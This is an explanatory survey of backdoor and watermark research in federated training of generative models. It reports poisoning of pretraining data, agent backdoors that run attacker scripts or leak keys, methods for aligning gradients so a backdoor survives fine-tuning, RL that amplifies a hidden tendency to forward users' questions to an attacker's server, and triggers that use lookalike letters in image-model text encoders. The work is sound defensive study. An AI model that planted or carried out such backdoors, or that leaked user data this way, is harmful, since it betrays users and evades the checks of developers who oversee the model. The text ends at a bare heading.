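# Backdoors and Watermarks in Generative AI Models Trained by Federated Learning

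## How federated training works, and what backdoors and watermarks are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines those changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. Researchers and companies have since extended the method to generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

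A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is in the input. A watermark is a mark that somebody adds to an output, a model or a set of training data in order to recognise it later. Backdoors are attacks and watermarks are usually protections, but backdoors and most watermarks are both faint patterns that a model has learned. In federated training, these patterns have to survive averaging with other participants' updates and any later training. A procedure that removes a backdoor will often remove a watermark too, and vice versa.

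### One round of training

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that answers patients' medical questions, but none of them may share its records with the others. They agree on a server, perhaps at a cloud company, and on a base model, which is a language model someone else has already trained on general text. Training then proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps.

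1. The server selects the clients for the round. With ten hospitals it will normally take all of them.
2. It broadcasts the current weights, $w_t$, to each selected client.
3. Each hospital *k* trains on its own records. It repeatedly applies the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ measures the model's average error on that hospital's data and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
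4. Each hospital uploads its result, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server combines the ten results.
5. The server installs the combination as the new shared model, and the next round begins.

The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client *k* and *n* is the total over all *K* clients. A hospital with 8,000 of the federation's 40,000 records has a weight of 0.2. Because the weights add up to one, the rule is equivalent to adding the weighted average of the clients' changes to the old model. If all ten hospitals are the same size, a change that only one of them makes enters the shared model at a tenth of its strength. But that hospital can push the model in the same direction again in the next round.

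Whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks produces a useful model can depend on the weights they started from. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network 600 images of its own. The averaged network performed badly when the pair had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same weights, which the server has just sent them. Letting clients take many local steps between uploads also reduces traffic. It cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with uploading after every step.

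### A few institutions or many devices

Federations come in two sizes, and the difference affects who can attack them. In the setting Avent and colleagues call cross-silo, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each client, and each can take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion in principle. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round, and 5% or more of them are likely to drop out. A given device will probably take part only once. By 2019, Google was using cross-device training for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for its QuickType keyboard.

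A dishonest hospital therefore gets many chances to repeat an attack, but its partners know who it is and presumably have a contract with it. An attacker who controls a phone gets few chances and has little to lose. The institutional setting currently matters more for large generative models because phones lack the memory to train them.

### Why federations train LoRA adapters

Most clients cannot train a language model from scratch (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, *Federated Large Language Models*, 2025), so federations concentrate on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower job. Even fine-tuning is demanding if every weight may change. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL, for example, occupies more than 6.9 gigabytes, before counting the extra memory that training needs (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, *When Foundation Model Meets Federated Learning*, 2023).

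The usual way out is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *m* columns and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *m* columns. The rank *r* is a small number that the federation chooses. Training starts with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*, so their product is zero and the adapter initially changes nothing. Clients train and share only *A* and *B*.

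An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it adapts. For a *d* × *m* matrix, an adapter of rank *r* has *r*(*d* + *m*) values instead of *dm* (*FedMomentum*, 2026). A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (*Differentially Private Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Model Using Federated Learning*, 2023). One square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 values, and its rank-32 adapter has 262,144. Adapting two such matrices in every layer takes 64 adapters with 16,777,216 trainable values in total, as many as one full matrix. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total for LLaMA2-7B-Chat at rank 32, out of more than 6.7 billion weights, so the adapters make up about 0.25% of the model. At two bytes per value, a hospital uploads about 34 megabytes per round instead of 13 gigabytes.

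LoRA complicates the averaging because averaging the clients' *B* and *A* matrices separately does not generally give the average of their products. To use single numbers as an example, if one client has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1 and another has *B* = 3 and *A* = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. A server that averages the *B*s and the *A*s separately gets 2 × 2 = 4. Some protocols accept this error. FLoRA avoids it by stacking all the clients' adapters and sending the whole stack back, which multiplies each client's download by the number of clients. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) finds that communication is still the main burden in federated LoRA. Its protocol, which trains both matrices for a while and then freezes one, moved 40.5% fewer bytes than FLoRA with only a slight loss of quality.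 Federations are therefore likely to keep using several aggregation rules, and a backdoor or watermark that survives one may not survive another.

The clearest example of such training in practice comes from drug discovery, where the model outputs molecular structures rather than text or images. In October 2025 the Berlin company Apheris announced, in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025), that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda were joining AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson to fine-tune OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. By Apheris' figures, the work took less than ten weeks and used more than 20,000 private structures. The resulting model beat every public model tested, as well as every model fine-tuned on one partner's data alone. In October 2026 Apheris listed a second federation,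 in which AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will train a model of how small molecules bind to proteins. There is less evidence of actual use for text and images. NVIDIA (2026) describes how to adapt models that handle both with its FLARE toolkit, and Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, calls medical records a classic case for the method, but these are a toolkit and a guide, not running services. Security researchers mostly split public datasets among simulated clients, and the ten hospitals used as an example here are also hypothetical.

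### Secure aggregation

Clients keep their records in federated training, but the updates they send can still reveal some of the data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) points out that in some language models, certain weights change only if a particular word occurs in the training text, so anyone who sees which weights changed can tell which of those words a user typed. The paper's remedy relies on the fact that the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates.

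For example, two hospitals might need to report changes of 5 and 9 to the same weight, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100, like a two-digit counter. They privately agree on a random number, or mask, say 40. The first hospital adds the mask to its change and sends 45. The second subtracts it and gets −31, which wraps to 69, and sends that. The server can't learn anything about either hospital's change from 45 or 69 alone. When the server adds the two numbers, the masks cancel, and the total of 114 wraps to 14, which is 5 plus 9.

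In a real federation, every pair of clients shares such a mask for every value in the update, so each of the ten hospitals applies nine masks per value. (A federation of two would not keep the numbers private, because either client could subtract its own from the sum to get the other's.) If a client drops out after the masks are set, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. Each client therefore distributes encrypted shares of its mask secrets among the others beforehand, so that enough remaining clients can jointly rebuild what is missing. But a server could falsely claim that a hospital had dropped out and so collect what it needs to unmask that hospital's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own, and the remaining clients will help remove either the shared masks or the individual mask for a given client, but never both.

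The full protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With 1,024 clients each sending about a million values, it multiplies traffic by 1.73. It also prevents the server from inspecting any single update for tampering.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, study a backdoor that fits the example of the ten hospitals. The medical model answers ordinary questions correctly. When a patient's question includes a request to suggest a clinic, the model still gives a sensible answer but adds praise for one specific clinic. The request is the trigger, and the backdoor is the association the model has learned between the request and the advertisement. Testing the model on questions without the trigger won't reveal the problem.

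*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea as two mappings inside one model. The clean mapping takes each ordinary input to its proper output, while the backdoor mapping takes any input that contains the trigger to a single target chosen by the attacker. Some triggers are rare words or fixed sentences. Others are sets of words that must appear in different parts of the prompt. A trigger can also be a writing style, such as that of the Bible, with no telltale word.

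The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If the hospitals' model praises the clinic in 190 of 200 triggered test questions, the ASR is 95%. The ASR means little without the rate at which the same behaviour occurs when the trigger is absent. Chen and colleagues report both. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat across ten clients, up to four of them malicious, with plain averaging and no defence. In one attack, the trigger was meant to elicit negative statements. This backdoor worked, as the model made such statements on 70.71% of triggered inputs and on none of the others. In another attack, the trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model complied 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, so the trigger had very little effect.

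Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Zhao and colleagues require the model's output to match the target exactly. This works for a fixed sentence but would not work for an advertisement that the model words differently each time. A difference of a few points in ASR between two studies therefore means little. The gap between triggered and untriggered inputs is more informative, as is persistence, which is how much of the backdoor remains after further training.

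### Three uses of watermarks

Watermarks answer three separate questions, and it is easy to run them together.

| Kind of watermark | Where the signal is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | In the generated text or image | Did this model produce this? |
| Ownership watermark | In the model's weights or behaviour | Whose model is this? |
| Training-data watermark | In the data, before anyone trains on them | Did somebody train a model on our data? |

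An output watermark is a slight statistical bias in the choice of words, or a pattern in the pixels, that people do not notice but the holder of a secret key can detect. If a leaflet with bad medical advice circulates, the hospitals could use the watermark to check whether their model wrote it.

An ownership watermark has a different purpose, which is to show who owns a model. If a company began selling a medical chatbot suspiciously like the hospitals' model, the hospitals would want to show that the weights are theirs. The watermark can be a pattern in the weights themselves or a set of odd, prearranged answers to secret test questions. The second kind works like a backdoor with a trigger that only the owners know, but it is used to prove ownership. Jiang and colleagues list illegal copying and redistribution among the unsolved problems in federated language models.

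A training-data watermark protects whoever supplied the text or images. A medical publisher might mark its articles and later test whether the hospitals' model had learned from them. This works only if the mark is "radioactive", meaning that it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on the marked data.

A positive result on one question does not answer the others. For example, a watermark in the leaflet would show that the hospitals' model generated it, but not who was running the model or whether they had any right to it.

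### Who can do harm

Several parties have a hand in the hospitals' model, and each controls something different.

- The supplier of the base model can deliver weights that already contain a backdoor. LoRA gives little protection here: in the tests of *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), ASR typically stayed near 100% after LoRA fine-tuning.
- A supplier of data can slip poisoned examples into material that the hospitals collect in good faith. This party takes no part in the training, and as Zhao and colleagues stress, the shared model can acquire a backdoor although every client and the server are honest.
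- A client controls its own data, its own training and the update it uploads. Security studies commonly assume, as Chen and colleagues do, that attackers hold fewer than half of the clients.
- The server sets the terms of training, combines the updates and hands out the finished model. The server that Zhu and colleagues imagine follows the protocol in every round and tampers with the model just before release, perhaps by arrangement with an outside vendor who wants the advertising.
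- Any participant can leak the model. A leaker need not alter a single weight. All ten hospitals must hold a working copy in order to train it, so if one turns up for sale, the file alone may not show which of them it came from.

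## Backdoors that arrive with the base language model

The ten hospitals start with a base model that its supplier trained on billions of words from the public web. Nobody has read all of that text, and anyone can add to it by publishing a web page. An attacker with no connection to the hospitals or the supplier can therefore get a backdoor into the model before the first round of federated training.

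### How web pages turn into a trigger

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. If a few hundred web pages contain the same odd string, always followed by gibberish, the model learns to predict gibberish after that string in the same way that it learns to predict "sincerely" after "Yours".

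Later training on clean text does little to remove the backdoor directly. The clean texts don't contain the trigger string, so the model never makes the prediction that training would have to correct. The backdoor may still fade, because the weights that store it also affect other predictions, and clean training changes those weights to improve them.

The attacker's effort depends on how many documents the attack needs. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered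 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

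Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

These were simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Continued pretraining on clean text alone slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

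### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues ran that test a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data, in three stages, to be an agent that operates a computer by issuing commands. The model imitates good answers in supervised fine-tuning, learns to favour the better of two answers in preference training, and earns rewards for completing tasks in reinforcement learning.

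The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can turn up in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything.

The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command. Each figure is an average over three training runs by Hu and colleagues.

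| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
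| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. The raw model has not learned the chat format in which the agent works. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, and the association it learned from the web text can then affect its responses. A hospital that tested only the raw model might find almost no sign of the backdoor.

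Success also rose with model size. All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the rise can't be due to larger models usually being trained on more text. Individual runs varied a lot, though. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ended with success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they did not train any above 4 billion parameters.

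On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore cluster on certain prompts, so an attacker gains less from repeating one request than the 32-try measure might suggest.

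Ordinary testing would probably miss this backdoor. The poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general benchmarks, and on prompts without a trigger they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The results depend heavily on how the attacker words the poison. The figures in the table come from documents that state the link between trigger and command as fact, in the style of an ordinary technical note. When the documents were sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ended at 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a habit of response, which later clean conversations overwrite, while statements teach a belief, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. This explanation fits the numbers, but they did not test it separately.

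The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues are not enough to produce a dependable agent backdoor of this kind. The agent study used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. They did not test the ordinary trigger at such low rates.

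### A backdoor that clean fine-tuning mostly removed

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had trained into models survived safety training, more often in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the experiment resembles an attack by a dishonest supplier more than one through poisoned web data.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, also studied a dishonest supplier and got a more reassuring result. They started with finished Qwen models that write and repair software, and trained them to upload a file of passwords and keys whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful repair sessions, as an innocent developer might. This clean training cut ASR from 100% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model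 and to 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove what was left of the backdoor. Its success rate stayed at 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and went from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion-parameter model. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, the larger model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so changes of one or two percentage points are not meaningful. The cause of the rise to 12% is unknown.

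The choice of clean data seems to matter. When Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 sessions, ASR only fell from 20% to 17%. Switching to 4,871 sessions that the model had not seen brought it down to 2%. However, the new sessions were failed repairs, while the old ones were successful, and the run with new sessions was also longer, so the novelty of the data may not fully explain the larger drop.

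### Strength and the direction of clean training

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with a short calculation. Let $L_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, a number that is low when the model readily gives the attacker's output in response to the trigger. Its gradient $G_{bd}$ points in the direction in weight space in which this loss rises fastest. $G_{cl}$ is the corresponding gradient for the clean task. One step of clean training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta G_{cl}$, and to a first approximation the backdoor loss becomes

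$$L_{bd}(\theta - \eta G_{cl}) \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

The first term on the right is the starting loss. A strong backdoor starts with a low loss, so its loss can rise further before the backdoor stops working. The second term depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of (2, 1). If the clean gradient is (1, −3), the dot product of the two gradients is 2 − 3 = −1, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.1 and the backdoor weakens. If the clean gradient is (1, −1), the dot product is +1, so the loss falls by 0.1 and the developer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor.

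To check this, the researchers made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants whose gradients neither agreed nor conflicted much with the clean task, the weakest backdoors ended at 23% ASR and the strongest at up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those whose gradients agreed better with the clean task generally survived better. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern using the cosine similarity of the gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). A backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% ASR after clean fine-tuning, while one with 0.60 stayed at 100%.

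A dishonest supplier can therefore prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training to raise both strength and agreement, using tasks similar in kind to the developer's but none of the developer's data. After clean fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 74%, compared with 20% without the extra training, and the 30-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 37%, compared with 7%. The formula can't predict how much of a given backdoor will remain, because it describes only a single small step and the gradients change direction over thousands of steps.

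### Why the results differ

The gap between 92.7% and 20% is partly due to how success was measured. Zhan and colleagues gave the model one try per prompt, and the comparable figure from Hu and colleagues is 50.9%. The triggers also differ. A fixed, odd-looking code comment is more like the rare string than like an ordinary file path, and the rare string worked on only 1.8% of single tries. On that comparison, the supplier's backdoor survived better than the one from the web.

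The two backdoors also started from different points. The supplier's backdoor had already reached 100% in the agent's working format before clean fine-tuning weakened it. The web backdoor had no such high starting rate, because the model learned the format and the clean task together. The supplier also taught its backdoor through examples of the agent obeying the trigger. These resemble the sample conversations that did badly in the pretraining study, so persistence may depend on how the model learned the association at least as much as on when. No experiment has yet varied the wording of the poison, the trigger and the stage of insertion together.

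Preference training gives conflicting results too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but clean preference training deactivated it. In the agent study, preference training had almost no effect on the backdoor. The preference data in that study concerned harmful requests in conversation, while the backdoor concerned computer commands, so the two gradients may have been largely unrelated.

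Clean reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much stronger when the hidden behaviour earns rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a faint tendency to forward the user's question to an outside server, which the attacker had set up to return correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Correct answers earn rewards, so training reinforced the behaviour, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The attacker did not alter the reinforcement learning data or the reward. With a lower share of poisoned examples at the start, the tendency was too weak for the same training to amplify.

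For the hospitals, a backdoor like this would send patients' questions to a stranger and could also distort the model's advice. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its answers, and Qwen3-8B's mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on new questions about printers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but kept forwarding questions to the server. The attack also works only if the model has internet access during training, which a careful hospital could prevent.

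### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

Hospitals that train LoRA adapters never change the base weights in which an inherited backdoor sits. The adapter can only add something on top that outweighs it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* works out how much is necessary for a simple linear classifier. If the adapted matrix is $W + sBA$, with a scaling factor $s$, then the correct answer beats the attacker's once $s$ exceeds

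$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{eff}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{W}}{\sigma_{BA}}$$

Here $\sigma_{W}$ and $\sigma_{BA}$ are the largest factors by which the base matrix and the adapter can stretch an input. The number $\rho_{bd}$ measures how strongly the trigger pushes the base model towards the attacker's answer, and $\rho_{eff}$ measures how far the adapter's support for the correct answer exceeds its own reaction to the trigger. If $\rho_{bd}$ is 0.5, $\rho_{eff}$ is 0.25 and $\sigma_{W}$ is 20 times $\sigma_{BA}$, the adapter would have to be scaled up 40 times to suppress the backdoor. Measured adapters were far weaker than the weights they adapted. Increasing the scaling factor on an ordinary adapter eventually suppressed the backdoor, but very large factors also reduced the model's normal accuracy.

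Fine-tuning every weight works better than LoRA, but not reliably. In a LLaMA model that judged whether film reviews were positive, with a single odd word as the trigger, full fine-tuning on clean data reduced ASR to 34%, while LoRA left it at 100%. On a task of judging whether sentences were grammatical, full fine-tuning also left ASR at 100%. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* proposes a modified form of LoRA that reduced ASR on the film-review task to 2%. It randomly weakens the base weights during training so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, keeps the adapter away from the base model's main directions, and scales the adapter up afterwards. But with this method, ASR on the grammar task stayed at 60% or more in two smaller models when the trigger was a whole sentence. All of these tests used classifiers, which choose from a few labels and don't write text.

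### The inherited backdoor in a federation

If only one of the ten hospitals plants a backdoor, averaging the hospitals' updates dilutes it. A backdoor inherited from the base model isn't diluted this way, because it is already in the starting weights that the server sends in full to every hospital. The hospitals then train honestly on clean records, so a defence that screens for outlying updates has no malicious update to detect.

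The calculation about gradients carries over as well. If each hospital takes one training step per round, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, G_{bd} \cdot G_k$$

where $G_k$ is the gradient on hospital *k*'s records and $n_k/n$ is that hospital's weight in the average. One hospital's data may wear the backdoor down while another's reinforces it, and the larger hospital counts for more. Nobody can calculate the sum without knowing the trigger.

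In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an inherited backdoor in a simulated federation. The server used GPT-4 to generate 10,000 synthetic training examples, but an attacker had secretly added instructions to GPT-4's prompt, so a fifth of the examples contained a trigger and a wrong label. The server trained a small text classifier, DistilBERT, on these examples and sent it to the clients as the starting model. The clients then trained it on clean data for 50 rounds.

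The backdoor barely faded. On news topic classification, ASR ended at 94% to 99%, compared with about 2% or less in federations that started from a clean model. ASR was nearly 100% on film reviews, but this is weaker evidence because the clean models also gave the attacker's answer on 11% to 42% of triggered reviews. In an image classifier that started from poisoned synthetic pictures, ASR was 74% to 79%. Accuracy on normal inputs mostly stayed close to that of the clean federations.

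A backdoor inherited from the base model can be more effective than one planted by a malicious client, and it doesn't require the attacker to take part in federated training. With 100 devices, 15 of which took part in each round, a single malicious client achieved an attack success rate of only 7% to 8% on the news task. With ten clients that all took part in every round, the malicious client reached about 99%, roughly the same as the inherited backdoor, but it had to keep attacking throughout training. Whether such a backdoor lasts after the client leaves is a separate problem.

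Li and colleagues argued that their attack would evade federated defences but tested it only with plain averaging. In a follow-up, *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2024) found that current defences gave only limited protection. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) passed on a backdoor through a contaminated public dataset instead of the starting weights, and again the clients behaved normally. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (2024) proposes keeping the signals inside the shared model within a normal range, on the grounds that triggers cause abnormal ones. This defence does not compare clients, and it outperformed existing defences in the paper's own tests.

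### How far the 2023 result applies today

The argument that no update stands out also applies to current generative models, since it doesn't depend on a model's output or size. It is even stronger for federations that use LoRA. In the 2023 experiment, the clients retrained the weights that held the backdoor, but hospitals that exchange LoRA adapters freeze the base model's weights and never send them. Inspecting the updates therefore can't reveal a backdoor that the base model already contained.

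The near-perfect survival over 50 rounds is a poor guide to generative models, because DistilBERT is tiny by current standards and only had to pick one label out of a few. The generative agents, which were trained centrally, kept anything from almost none of the backdoor to more than 90%, depending on the trigger, the poison and the number of tries. There is also some direct evidence that a backdoor can fade in a federated language model. Zhu and colleagues let a client fine-tune their backdoored medical model on a few small batches of clean questions and answers, which gradually suppressed the hidden clinic advertisement. They attribute this to the trigger being a meaning rather than a rare word. A request for a clinic can plausibly occur in clean medical data, where an ordinary answer follows it. This would also explain why the file-path trigger of Hu and colleagues persisted, if few such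 paths occurred in their clean data.

The hospitals could try to clean the base model themselves. The evidence favours changing all the weights and using data that the model has not seen, but that would give up the small uploads that LoRA makes possible. To keep the uploads small, the server could instead fine-tune the whole model once on new public medical text before the hospitals train their adapters. None of the experiments described here tried this. The hospitals would also have trouble telling whether it had worked, because they don't know the trigger, and scanning a finished model for unknown triggers is also difficult. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which helps whatever the trigger is, but this doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends the wrong clinic, because it issues no command.

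## Backdoors in image generators

An image generator consists of several networks that work in sequence, and more than one of them can contain a backdoor. Suppose the ten hospitals also want a model that generates synthetic photographs of skin conditions, so they can train diagnostic software without pictures of real patients. A backdoor's location in this model affects who could have planted it, what it can do and how well it survives further training.

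### The parts of a latent diffusion model

Stable Diffusion and many similar generators are latent diffusion models, which have three main parts:

- The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
- The denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, guided by the embeddings.
- The autoencoder converts between pixels and latents, the compressed form of an image in which the denoising network works. Its encoder compresses the training images, and its decoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

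To train the denoising network, a developer adds known noise to the latent of a real image and has the network predict that noise. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, t, h) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step *t* and *h* stands for the embeddings. The embeddings enter the network through cross-attention layers, which determine how strongly each word influences each region of the picture.

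*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard design keeps the text encoder frozen. A federation will therefore most likely train LoRA adapters in the denoising network and leave the text encoder and the autoencoder unchanged, although some watermarks sit in the autoencoder's decoder. Some developers also adapt the text encoder because this can improve the images. If a federation follows the standard design, a backdoor in the text encoder has to come from the base model, but a dishonest client can still try to plant one in the denoising network.

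### Backdoors in the text encoder

A backdoored text encoder misreports what the prompt means. If *E* is the original encoder and *E′* the backdoored one, the attacker wants

$$E'(p) \approx E(p) \quad \text{and} \quad E'(p + \text{trigger}) \approx E(q)$$

for any ordinary prompt *p* and a target prompt *q*. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "a dog on a bench" at (1, 0) and "a bird on a bench" at (0, 1). The backdoored encoder still gives (1, 0) for the first prompt, but if the "o" in "dog" is the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, it gives something close to (0, 1). The denoising network then correctly draws the wrong thing. A backdoor of this kind can only call up pictures that the denoising network is already able to draw.

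This method, called Rickrolling, dates from when Stable Diffusion had a single text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. Together they have about 5.6 billion parameters. Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested how many of these encoders an attacker has to change. They used the Cyrillic "o" as the trigger and compared fully retraining the encoders with training only LoRA adapters.

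| What the trigger changes | Encoders the attacker has to change | ASR, all encoders fully retrained | ASR, adapters only | Adapter size, as a share of all encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| The visual style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 0.14% |
| An action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

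The clean encoders offer some protection against replacing the whole scene, which worked 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were backdoored. The clean encoders offer no protection against swapping one object for another, since backdooring CLIP-G alone was enough. Actions were harder to change even with all three encoders backdoored, perhaps because the denoising network has more influence over how figures in a picture relate to each other.

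Other models judged whether each picture matched the target, and some of the tests used only 50 captions, so differences of a point or two between the columns mean little. The adapters' small size is the more important result. At two bytes per value, the adapter that swaps objects is less than 13 megabytes. In a federation that did train its text encoders, a malicious update could be as small as an honest one. However, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the encoders and did not average the adapters with anyone else's.

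The trigger also has to get into a prompt. A user might copy a prompt that contains it from a website, or a tool that rewrites prompts might insert the lookalike letter. The hospitals could block this trigger by converting lookalike letters to standard ones before the prompt reaches the encoder, but that wouldn't stop a trigger made of ordinary words.

### Backdoors in the denoising network

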